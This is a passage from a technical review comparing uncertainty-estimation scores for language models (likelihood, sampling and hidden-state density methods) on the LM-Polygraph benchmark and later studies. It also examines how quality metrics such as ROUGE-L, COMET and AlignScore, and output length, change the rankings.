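| Perplexity | 0.24 / 0.29 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.41 / 0.43 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
| SAR | 0.33 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.48 |
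| DegMat | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.35 / 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.44 |
| MD | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.02 / −0.04 | 0.29 / 0.38 | 0.02 / 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.14 / −0.14 | −0.13 / −0.11 | 0.29 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.02 |
| RDE | −0.02 / 0.03 | −0.04 / −0.04 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.14 |
| HUQ with MD | 0.24 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.47 | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 0.47 |

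On CoQA, all three density scores are close to random. On TriviaQA, MD and RMD are worse than random for both models, so answers that score as more familiar tend to be slightly worse. Using MD to decide which trivia answers to withhold would leave users with worse answers than withholding them at random.

MSP has the highest mean in the table for Stable LM and ties with SAR for Mistral, although it needs only the answer the system has already generated. Sampling scores do better on CoQA and TriviaQA, where DegMat has the best result for both models. Sampling scores can do well without an entailment model. Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap among the sampled answers, averages 0.42 for Stable LM and 0.46 for Mistral, compared with 0.35 and 0.43 for semantic entropy.

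Another likelihood score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), matches MSP's means of 0.43 and 0.48. It uses an entailment model to separate the language model's alternatives for each token into those that preserve the meaning and those that contradict it. The token's score is the share of the probability on alternatives that preserve the meaning. If "Paris" could have been "the" in another phrasing, CCP leaves out "the" but counts "London".

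### Multiple choice

The order of likelihood and sampling reverses on MMLU, where likelihood does better. MSP, the likelihood score, has a PRR of 0.52 for Stable LM and 0.47 for Mistral, compared with 0.22 and 0.39 for semantic entropy. Vashurin and colleagues attribute this to the format. The model chooses from a few options and writes a very short answer, so the samples have little room to differ in useful ways.

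Sampling noise probably adds to the problem. Suppose a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.7 on one question and 0.6 on another. MSP uses these probabilities directly, so it always ranks the second answer as more uncertain. A score that counts how often the preferred option appears in ten samples would put the two answers in the wrong order 24% of the time and tie them another 17% of the time. Sampling helps when one meaning has many wordings whose probabilities need adding up, but a multiple-choice answer such as "B" has only one wording.

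### The mathematics exception

GSM8K is the only dataset where density scores do well for both models. For Mistral, MD reaches 0.38 and RMD 0.39, above perplexity (0.31) and DegMat (0.34) but below MSP (0.47). For Stable LM, MD reaches 0.29, below MSP and perplexity but slightly above DegMat.

Mistral solves 38% of the GSM8K problems. If each score achieved a constant share of the oracle's gain at every rejection rate, withholding the half of the solutions rated most uncertain by MD would raise accuracy on the rest to about 52%, and using MSP instead would raise it to about 56%.

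Vashurin and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possibility is that failed solutions look different from successful ones. The reference solutions average 129 tokens, compared with about four for the answers in CoQA and TriviaQA. A base model that starts repeating itself or producing text unrelated to the problem could generate enough odd text to shift the average hidden state. A wrong trivia answer is usually another name, in the same form as the correct one.

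MD may instead reflect how hard the problem is. Harder problems may need longer or less typical solutions, and the model would get more of them wrong whether or not the solutions looked odd. Comparing MD's values for right and wrong solutions to the same problem would help separate the two explanations, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

### Summaries and translations

For summaries and translations, the sampling scores do better on average. The table gives each task's mean PRR over its datasets and quality metrics, again with Stable LM before Mistral. The last column is the benchmark's own average over the six combinations of dataset and metric, four of which are for translation.

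| Score | Summarisation | Translation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.17 / 0.06 | 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Perplexity | 0.11 / −0.17 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.26 / 0.23 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| SAR | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.28 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
| DegMat | 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.25 |
| MD | 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.04 |
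| RDE | −0.36 / −0.05 | 0.04 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |
| HUQ with MD | −0.17 / −0.15 | 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.08 / 0.14 |

RMD is the best density score for Stable LM, but its overall result of 0.08 is less than a tenth of the oracle's gain. On translation, MSP and perplexity beat all three density scores for both models. Ren and colleagues also found perplexity to be the better predictor of translation quality.

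The summarisation column is less reliable than the translation column. It depends on a single dataset, where nearly all the summaries have AlignScore values close to zero, and the two quality metrics sometimes give very different results. RDE's value for Stable LM, for instance, averages −0.13 by ROUGE-L and −0.59 by AlignScore.

### How much density contributes to HUQ

HUQ with MD, which combines density with likelihood, is among the strongest methods for question answering, with means of 0.42 and 0.47. Vashurin and colleagues list it with CCP, MSP, SAR and lexical similarity as the best overall. The individual results suggest that most of its strength comes from likelihood rather than density.

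On CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU, HUQ's PRR never differs from perplexity's by more than 0.01. For Mistral's translations, the two PRRs match to two decimal places on both datasets and by both quality metrics. HUQ's likelihood component therefore seems to be perplexity or something very close to it, and MD seems to hardly affect the ranking.

The results again differ on GSM8K, where HUQ reaches 0.50 for Stable LM, compared with 0.43 for perplexity and 0.29 for MD. This is the best result of any score for that model on GSM8K, ahead of 0.45 for the average entropy of the token distributions. For Mistral, HUQ reaches 0.48, far above perplexity's 0.31 and MD's 0.38, but MSP reaches 0.47 without any reference data, and CCP reaches 0.53.

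These results agree with what Ren and colleagues found when they added percentile ranks: a mixture improves on perplexity when the density score contains some information that perplexity lacks. However, HUQ does worse than both perplexity and MD on XSum summaries rated by AlignScore, scoring −0.29 for Stable LM and −0.35 for Mistral.

### Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores

The Rényi and Fisher–Rao scores, which Darrin and colleagues designed to detect shifted inputs, also rank answers poorly. For question answering, their mean PRRs are 0.06 and 0.08 with Stable LM, and both are −0.16 with Mistral. For summaries and translations, the means lie between −0.11 and −0.06. These scores use token probabilities rather than hidden states, so density scores aren't the only shift detectors that do badly in this benchmark.

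The sign of these scores may explain part of the failure, though. The benchmark uses the distance from a uniform distribution, and its formulas, like those in Darrin and colleagues' paper, give higher values to more confident distributions. On Mistral's TriviaQA answers, the Rényi score has a PRR of −0.26, while average token entropy, which rises as distributions become flatter, has a PRR of 0.64. We would expect roughly this result if the code follows the printed formulas and treats high values as indicating uncertainty.

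Reversing the sign would probably improve many of the results, but not all. On Stable LM's MMLU answers, both scores reach 0.41 without the reversal. The benchmark also omits the version that compares an output with its nearest reference text. That version was the better detector for dialogue and for BLOOMZ, the general-purpose model in Darrin and colleagues' tests.

### Too little shift to detect

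The near-zero values for density seem to contradict Ren and colleagues' findings mostly because the two studies measured different things. In Ren and colleagues' study, RMD predicted summary quality well across pooled datasets, but hardly at all within the BBC summaries. LM-Polygraph tests only within datasets, taking its reference examples and test questions from the same dataset and computing a separate PRR for each one.

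A model may be able to answer a TriviaQA question about a river but not one about a film. Both are typical trivia questions, so there is no obvious reason for their hidden-state distances to 1,000 other trivia questions to differ. The token probabilities of the answers can differ, because a model that has not learned an answer tends to spread its probability over several.

This explanation has the best support, because it predicts the poor results that both studies found within familiar datasets. It doesn't explain the GSM8K results, unless some of the solutions are unusual enough to count as shifted outputs.

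LM-Polygraph does not test fitting the Gaussian on one dataset and ranking the answers within another. In a comparable test by Ren and colleagues, output RMD had some success at ranking summaries within Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, although its in-domain Gaussian was fitted to BBC data.

Vashurin and colleagues do combine all the datasets in another part of the benchmark, which converts raw scores into confidence values between 0 and 1. But their comparison of PRR before and after the conversion includes no density scores.

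### Too few examples for the covariance

The size of the reference set may also hold the density scores back. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, as do those of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, and Stable LM 2 12B's have 5,120. A covariance matrix in 4,096 dimensions has

$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 4{,}097}{2} = 8{,}390{,}656$$

distinct entries. The 1,000 reference embeddings contain only 4,096,000 numbers in total, so there are more entries to estimate than numbers to estimate them from.

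A covariance matrix fitted to $n$ points has a rank of at most $n-1$, so the points vary in at most $n-1$ independent directions. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,097 directions have no variance, so the matrix has no inverse and MD can't be computed as defined. LM-Polygraph has about a quarter of an example per dimension, while Ren and colleagues had far more. For translation, they used 100,000 examples in 512 dimensions, or about 195 per dimension. For summarisation, they used 10,000, or about ten per dimension if their PEGASUS model was the large version, which has 1,024 dimensions.

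Software can work around the missing inverse, but the choice of method can determine the ranking. For example, two reference points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0 along the second. One method adds a small constant, such as 0.001, to both variances. A new embedding at (3, 0) then has an MD of about 9, and one at (0, 0.2) has an MD of 40. Another method, the pseudo-inverse, ignores every direction without variance, so it gives the first embedding 9 and the second 0. The two methods rank the embeddings in opposite orders, and the reference data provide no basis for choosing between them.

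The descriptions of MD in the two LM-Polygraph papers don't specify which remedy the code applies. If the code adds a small constant, the distance would mostly measure how far an embedding lies outside the space spanned by the 1,000 examples. If it uses a pseudo-inverse, the distance would ignore about three quarters of the dimensions. RMD needs two covariance matrices, and the first release also used only 1,000 examples for the background Gaussian, so subtracting one distance from the other could compound the error.

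However, the sample size can't be the only cause of the poor results. RDE reduces the number of dimensions before it estimates a covariance matrix, which should avoid the problem as long as it keeps far fewer than 1,000 dimensions. It does better than MD on MMLU, at 0.14 and 0.23, but it is close to random on CoQA and TriviaQA and worse than MD on XSum. The GSM8K results also show that a distance fitted on 1,000 examples can carry useful information. Ren and colleagues' RMD predicted quality poorly within the BBC summaries even with ten times as many examples.

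A direct test would be to refit MD on larger samples and check whether its PRR rises. TriviaQA has 138,384 training questions and XSum has 204,045 articles, which is enough data for this test. Vashurin and colleagues report no such test, so the effect of sample size on their results is unknown.

### General models and their own outputs

The studies also use different models. Ren and colleagues used their models' fine-tuning data as the in-domain reference. But 1,000 trivia questions are a poor guide to the training data of general decoder-only models such as Mistral and Stable LM, so a question unlike these 1,000 could still be on a subject that the training covered well.

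The two experiments don't isolate this factor, because their models, tasks, reference sets and measures all differed. Darrin and colleagues' trial with BLOOMZ suggests that density scores work less well on general models even for shift detection. Instruction tuning doesn't seem to be the cause, since MD is just as weak for the base models Llama 2, Mistral and Stable LM as for Vicuna.

A less obvious difference may be in the reference outputs. Ren and colleagues fitted the in-domain output Gaussian to human-written text. Vashurin and colleagues average hidden states over the generated tokens. If their code treats the reference examples the same way, their Gaussian describes the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, and a common type of mistake would lie close to its centre. This too is untested, and refitting the Gaussian on the reference answers would be an easy way to check it.

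### CoCoA

Later work with the LM-Polygraph library has concentrated on likelihood and sampling. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, propose multiplying a likelihood score for the answer by its average dissimilarity to $M$ sampled answers:

$$U_{\text{CoCoA}} = U_{\text{likelihood}}(y) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(1 - g(y, y^{(i)})\right).$$

A small separate model computes $g$, a similarity between 0 and 1. The likelihood score can be perplexity, average token entropy or $-\log P(y \mid x)$, a version of MSP that ranks outputs in the same order as the MSP formula above.

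Suppose one answer has a negative log-probability of 0.5 and an average dissimilarity of 0.4, and a second has values of 1.0 and 0.1. The second answer is more uncertain by likelihood alone, but CoCoA reverses the order, giving the first 0.20 and the second 0.10. The model might phrase the second answer in many ways without ever contradicting it.

CoCoA compares the samples only with the answer that the user will see, whereas DegMat and semantic entropy measure disagreement among all the samples. The results got worse when the researchers replaced CoCoA's second factor with the average dissimilarity between all pairs of samples, and also when they added the two factors instead of multiplying them.

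The experiments used the benchmark's seven datasets and prompts with the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B. The table shows PRRs averaged over the three models for answers generated by always picking the most probable token.

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Perplexity | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
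| SAR | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| DegMat | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| CoCoA with MSP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

On question answering with Mistral, MSP scores 0.475 and semantic entropy scores 0.423, almost the same as the 0.48 and 0.43 in the earlier benchmark. CoCoA with MSP scores 0.509. Its advantage is larger in translation, where it beats both MSP and SAR for every model.

The summarisation results can't be compared with the earlier ones, because AlignScore now compares each summary with the article instead of the reference summary. With that change, likelihood performs better than sampling, reversing their earlier order.

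The ranking also depends on how the system chooses its answer. In a second set of experiments, the researchers drew several samples and kept the one with the highest probability. For Llama's question answering, perplexity then scored 0.532 and MSP 0.395. Under the first procedure, MSP had scored slightly higher, with 0.409 to perplexity's 0.381. A comparison that includes only one of these two likelihood scores could therefore make a sampling or density method look better than it is.

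CoCoA outperforms the methods that had already done well in the benchmark. The baselines cover likelihood, sampling and mixtures of the two, but no density scores, so the experiments provide no new evidence on MD, RMD or RDE.

### Knowledge gaps, multiple answers and ambiguous questions

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) test whether the baselines still work when the model has a reason other than ignorance to be uncertain. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, one accepts any of several answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one omits a detail needed to answer it, so the right response is to ask for clarification.

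The comparison covers 16 scores on five models: GPT-4.1 and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5 labeled each response correct or incorrect. The table gives the mean prediction rejection ratio (PRR) over the five models, calculated for rejection rates up to 75%.

| Score | Single answer | Several valid answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three types |
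|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Monte Carlo sequence entropy | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| DegMat | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA with MSP | 0.596 | 0.422 | 0.447 | 0.410 |

On questions with a single answer, sequence probability performs about as well as semantic entropy, and semantic density, the sampling score from Qiu and Miikkulainen, performs much better than both, but it has no lead on the other two types of question. With all three types combined, Monte Carlo sequence entropy and semantic entropy are the best of the 16 scores, but only about 0.01 above sequence probability. The single-answer values are higher than those in the earlier benchmark, but the models, questions,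 judge and rejection limit are all different, so the higher values don't show that the scores have improved since 2024.

Questions with several valid answers make a well-informed model look uncertain. If the model splits its probability equally among $N$ correct answers, each has a probability of $1/N$ and a negative log-probability of $\log N$. For ten answers, this is 2.3, compared with 0 when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer. Sampled answers also disagree, since each may name a different correct answer.

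Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer one reading confidently, so the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Sampling can't correct this if every sample is based on the same reading.

Goloburda and colleagues recognise hidden-state scores as a separate family but leave them out. They choose the families that are most widely used and need only token probabilities and sampled text, which also lets them include GPT-4.1.

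The omission leaves open whether density scores help on questions with several valid answers. The distance between hidden states doesn't automatically grow when a model divides its probability among several good answers, so these questions might distort MD less than they distort MSP or semantic entropy. That would be of little use if MD still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as it mostly couldn't on CoQA and TriviaQA.

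## How quality metrics and output length change the ranking

A prediction rejection ratio is only as reliable as the quality ratings used to compute it. Most of the ratings in the LM-Polygraph benchmark come from automatic metrics, and changing the metric can reverse the order of two uncertainty scores on the same outputs. Output length can also reverse the order, because it affects both many quality metrics and many uncertainty scores.

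### How each metric can give a wrong rating

The shared word sequence that ROUGE-L looks for can have gaps. If the longest one has $\ell$ words, the output has $n$ and the reference has $r$, precision is $\ell/n$ and recall is $\ell/r$. Most papers use F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{n + r}.$$

Vashurin and colleagues point out that one negation can reverse the meaning of an answer while barely changing its quality score. If the reference is "The bridge is open to traffic", the output "The bridge is not open to traffic" has an F1 of 12/13, or 0.92, while the correct answer "Yes" has an F1 of 0.

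ROUGE-L also penalises full sentences. When the reference is one word and an output of $n$ words contains it once, F1 is $2/(n+1)$. The answer "Paris" gets 1.0, and "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29. Recall ignores output length, which avoids this problem but lets a model get full marks by listing several answers, one of which is right.

COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Its inputs are the source sentence, the output and a reference translation, so it can give a high rating to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. It is likely to be weaker at detecting small factual errors. A fluent translation with one wrong number may still get a high rating, even if the reader needs that number.

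AlignScore uses RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to estimate whether one text supports another. Its training data cover entailment, paraphrase, fact verification and several related tasks. In question answering, the output only has to support the reference answer, so AlignScore may not penalize false additions. For example, "Paris, the largest city in Spain" could get a high score if the reference is "Paris".

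For a model-as-judge rating, researchers prompt a large language model to compare the answer with the reference, and it usually returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect". The label depends on the judge and the wording of the prompt. Vashurin and colleagues had GPT-4 label the claims in their generated biographies and checked a sample by hand. GPT-4 agreed with people on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Arabic, Russian and Chinese ones. However, the Russian sample may not represent the full set. It contained 15.6% false claims, whereas GPT-4 labelled 58.6% of all the Russian claims as unsupported, a gap too large for an 11% disagreement rate to explain.

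*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares ROUGE-L and a GPT-4o-mini judge with human labels on 200 answers from a Mistral model. Both methods caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 73.6% for the judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the error rates would probably be lower in a random sample.

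### COMET and AlignScore disagree about translations

On Mistral's French-to-English translations, with COMET as the quality metric, perplexity has a PRR of 0.37 and DegMat, which measures disagreement between samples, has a PRR of 0.22. With AlignScore as the metric, perplexity's PRR falls to 0.12 and DegMat's stays at 0.22, even though the translations and uncertainty scores are the same.

The table shows the benchmark's PRRs averaged over both models and both language pairs. It includes two versions of DegMat. One measures how similar two samples are with an entailment model, and the other uses word overlap, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number found in either.

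| Score | COMET | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Perplexity | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| SAR | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| DegMat, entailment | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DegMat, word overlap | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| MD | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| RMD | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| RDE | −0.06 | 0.01 |

Entailment DegMat is the weakest of the likelihood and sampling scores under COMET but by far the strongest under AlignScore. Density scores are poor under both metrics, but the gap between them and the other scores changes a lot. MSP leads RMD by 0.38 under COMET and by less than 0.03 under AlignScore. On Stable LM's translations, RMD beats perplexity under AlignScore, scoring 0.09 against 0.06 for French and 0.10 against 0.07 for German.

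Likelihood's large advantage over density on translation depends on using COMET as the quality metric. That could be because COMET measures translation quality better, or because it favours common, predictable wording, which also has a high probability. The benchmark has no human ratings of these translations to test these explanations.

### Entailment in both the metric and the score

AlignScore was trained partly on entailment data, and the better version of DegMat uses an entailment model. If both models make similar mistakes, AlignScore will make DegMat look better than it is. None of the studies discussed here tests this directly, but the two versions of DegMat offer some indirect evidence, because they differ only in how they measure similarity.

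The word-overlap version is ahead of the entailment version by 0.07 under COMET and behind it by about 0.18 under AlignScore. Two other sampling scores in the benchmark also come in both versions, so the three scores give twelve comparisons across the two models and two language pairs. In all twelve, word overlap does better under COMET and entailment does better under AlignScore.

A shared bias could produce this result, but so could AlignScore and the entailment model both detecting changes of meaning that COMET misses. In the second case, DegMat's lead under AlignScore would reflect a real advantage.

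The question-answering results are consistent with some bias but don't prove it either. On CoQA and TriviaQA, which are scored with AlignScore, the entailment version of DegMat leads the word-overlap version by 0.04 to 0.07. On the two datasets scored by accuracy, it leads by 0.01 to 0.02 on MMLU and trails by 0.08 to 0.09 on GSM8K. But entailment models may be bad at comparing mathematical solutions whatever the metric, which could also explain the GSM8K result. Human ratings of the same translations would be a better test.

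This kind of bias would affect how far density scores trail DegMat, but it couldn't explain why density scores perform poorly. They don't use entailment, and their PRRs on translation are also close to zero under COMET.

### Summaries with almost no good outputs

The largest reversals are on XSum, the BBC summarisation dataset. The table gives the PRRs for both models. Conditional pointwise mutual information (CPMI) is a likelihood score that compares the probability of the summary given the article with the probability of the summary's more uncertain tokens without the article. It is high when those tokens are likely even without the article, which suggests that they depend little on it.

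| Score | Stable LM, ROUGE-L | Stable LM, AlignScore | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPMI | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Average token entropy | 0.00 | −0.41 | 0.07 | −0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| MD | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| RMD | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| RDE | −0.13 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

With Stable LM, CPMI is far better than every other score in the benchmark under ROUGE-L but little better than random under AlignScore. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the problem may lie with ROUGE-L. RDE falls from −0.13 under ROUGE-L to −0.59 under AlignScore, so using it to withhold summaries would remove the best ones first, as measured by AlignScore. With Mistral, the CPMI and RDE values hardly depend on the metric.

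The average AlignScore rating is only 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, so at most 6% of Stable LM's summaries (120 of 2,000) and 14% of Mistral's (280) can have a rating of 0.5 or higher. A small group of summaries with an unusual format could therefore produce a value as extreme as −0.59.

The PRRs are also a poor guide to practical benefit. Even with a perfect ordering, withholding half of the summaries could at most double Stable LM's average, from 0.03 to 0.06. If semantic entropy, with its PRR of 0.30, achieved 30% of that gain, the average would be about 0.04, which is still too low for the system to be useful.

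The ratings may be low partly because the benchmark compares each summary with a single reference summary, so an accurate summary that mentions different details can get a low rating. The later CoCoA experiments compared summaries with the article instead, and likelihood then did better than sampling. The XSum results are therefore weak evidence for any ranking of the three families.

### How a threshold changes AUROC

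AUROC requires a threshold for graded ratings, and papers set it differently. In the original evaluation of semantic entropy, Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3. Several later papers used 0.5.

This choice can decide a comparison, as three example answers show. Suppose the question is when the Battle of Hastings took place and the reference answer is "1066".

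| Answer | ROUGE-L | Label at 0.3 | Label at 0.5 | Rank by score A | Rank by score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1066" | 1.0 | Correct | Correct | 2 | 3 |
| "It was in 1066" | 0.4 | Correct | Incorrect | 3 | 1 |
| "1215" | 0.0 | Incorrect | Incorrect | 1 | 2 |

Rank 1 is the most uncertain answer. Score A ranks the wrong date first, so its AUROC is 1.0 at the lower threshold. Score B ranks the long answer first and has an AUROC of 0.5. At the higher threshold, the long answer also counts as wrong, so A's AUROC falls to 0.5 and B's rises to 1.0. Score B looks perfect at this threshold because both it and the quality metric penalise long answers.

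Even with the lower threshold of 0.3, a correct answer passes against a one-word reference only if it has at most five words. Kuhn and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with exact matching and with ROUGE-1. TriviaQA's references are mostly single words or very short phrases, so their models had to give short answers to match them. Newer models that answer in full sentences would fail the same test more often.

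PRR doesn't need a threshold, but it still depends on the quality ratings. "It was in 1066" would have a rating of 0.4, so an uncertainty score would also get a higher PRR if using it meant withholding this answer before one with a perfect rating.

### The response-length bias study

In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) examine when errors in the correctness labels change the ranking of uncertainty scores. They distinguish errors unrelated to the uncertainty score from errors affected by something that also affects the score, such as output length.

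Unrelated errors do limited damage. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive for the measured AUROC then simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Each AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the ranking stays the same as long as $a + b$ is above 1.

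Labelling errors that depend on answer length affect some uncertainty scores more than others. MSP tends to be higher for longer answers, and ROUGE-L F1 tends to mark those answers as wrong. A long correct answer is therefore likely to have both a high MSP and an "incorrect" label, which improves MSP's measured performance. The same labels would worsen the measured performance of a score that tends to be lower for long answers.

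Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores with seven correctness metrics, on four question-answering datasets and four instruction-tuned models of about seven billion parameters each. They asked the models for brief but complete sentences, which made the answers longer than most of the reference answers. They also used length as a baseline, counting longer answers as more uncertain.

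The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the quality metric. MSP, perplexity and classifiers trained on hidden states changed rank the most. Output length, used as a score by itself, was competitive with the uncertainty scores when the quality labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when they came from AlignScore or a prompted judge.

Four human annotators then labeled each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three datasets. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed most with these labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1, which requires the whole reference to appear in the output. Agreement for ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied between datasets. AlignScore was much less sensitive to the threshold.

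The human check is limited because the answers came from Qwen2.5-7B and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is from the same model family. If related models make the same errors or use similar phrasing, the judge's agreement with people might differ for other models' answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* reports a similar comparison. The table shows its AUROCs averaged over three question-answering datasets, first with labels from ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and then with labels from the GPT-4o-mini judge. EigenScore uses the covariance of hidden states across several sampled answers, while LogDet uses the covariance within one answer.

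| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

For both models, EigenScore ranks above semantic entropy under ROUGE-L but below it under the judge. The largest change is for perplexity on Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, where AUROC falls from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the lower value. Relative to the starting value, the drop is 31%.

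Showing the models five example answers reduced most of the discrepancies, probably because their answers then looked more like the references. For Llama, perplexity scored 0.783 under ROUGE-L and 0.784 under the judge. For Mistral, perplexity still fell from 0.806 under ROUGE-L to 0.645 under the judge.

Neither study includes MD, RMD or RDE. EigenScore and LogDet use hidden states but no reference data, so we can't infer directly from their losses how density scores would do. Density scores could still have their own length bias. An average over two tokens varies more than an average over thirty, so short outputs may lie further from the centre of the Gaussian. If so, MD would look worse than it is under ROUGE-L F1, which favours short outputs.

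That could have lowered MD's results in the first LM-Polygraph release, which used ROUGE-L. But it can't be the main reason they were low, because MD was just as weak in the later benchmark on CoQA and TriviaQA, scored with AlignScore, and on MMLU, scored with accuracy.

### Does length explain the weakness of density?

If density scores failed mainly because averaging over tokens dilutes errors, they would do well on short outputs and worse on longer ones. Vashurin and colleagues divided the outputs of both models into seven bands by length, with about the same number of outputs in each. The table gives the PRRs with AlignScore as the metric and lengths in characters.

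| Length | MSP | Semantic entropy | DegMat, entailment | MD | RMD | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.48 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.23 | 0.12 | −0.22 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.78 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
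| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.63 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

MD scores highest on the shortest outputs, at 0.12, and lowest on outputs of 7 to 24 characters, at −0.48, then recovers somewhat on longer ones. RMD and RDE also show no steady trend with length, but MSP declines from 0.71 to 0.26 as outputs get longer. On the longest outputs, semantic entropy scores 0.44 and DegMat 0.63.

Vashurin and colleagues conclude that likelihood is best for very short outputs and sampling for longer ones. However, their length bands are a poor test of the effect of length because they mix tasks. XSum's reference summaries average 30 tokens and the reference translations 33, so outputs from both tasks probably fall into the same bands. The translations have average AlignScores between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.03 and 0.07 for the summaries. In a band that contains both, any uncertainty score that tends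 to be higher for summaries will have a high PRR, even if it doesn't separate good translations from bad ones.

The size of the values suggests that this is what happened. With AlignScore, DegMat scores at most 0.31 on any single translation or summarisation dataset, but reaches 0.77 and 0.78 in the bands where those outputs probably fall. Semantic entropy peaks at 0.30 on the same datasets and at 0.72 in those bands.

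Mixing tasks can hurt MD in the same way. Because each dataset has its own Gaussian, a distance of 5,000 may be high for one dataset and ordinary for another. MD's lowest PRR on any of the question-answering datasets is −0.14, so its ranking of answers within those datasets can't easily explain the −0.48.

On individual datasets, MD does badly on the short answers of CoQA and TriviaQA and best on the long solutions of GSM8K, the opposite of what we would expect if length diluted the scores. Length may still limit density scores on some tasks, but it doesn't explain why they fail on short answers. Measuring its effect would require dividing the outputs of a single dataset into length bands.

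### Semantic entropy on longer one-sentence answers

The high values for semantic entropy in the longer bands also seem to conflict with *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), which found that the score becomes less informative as answers get longer. On five question-answering datasets, answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, compared with 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B.

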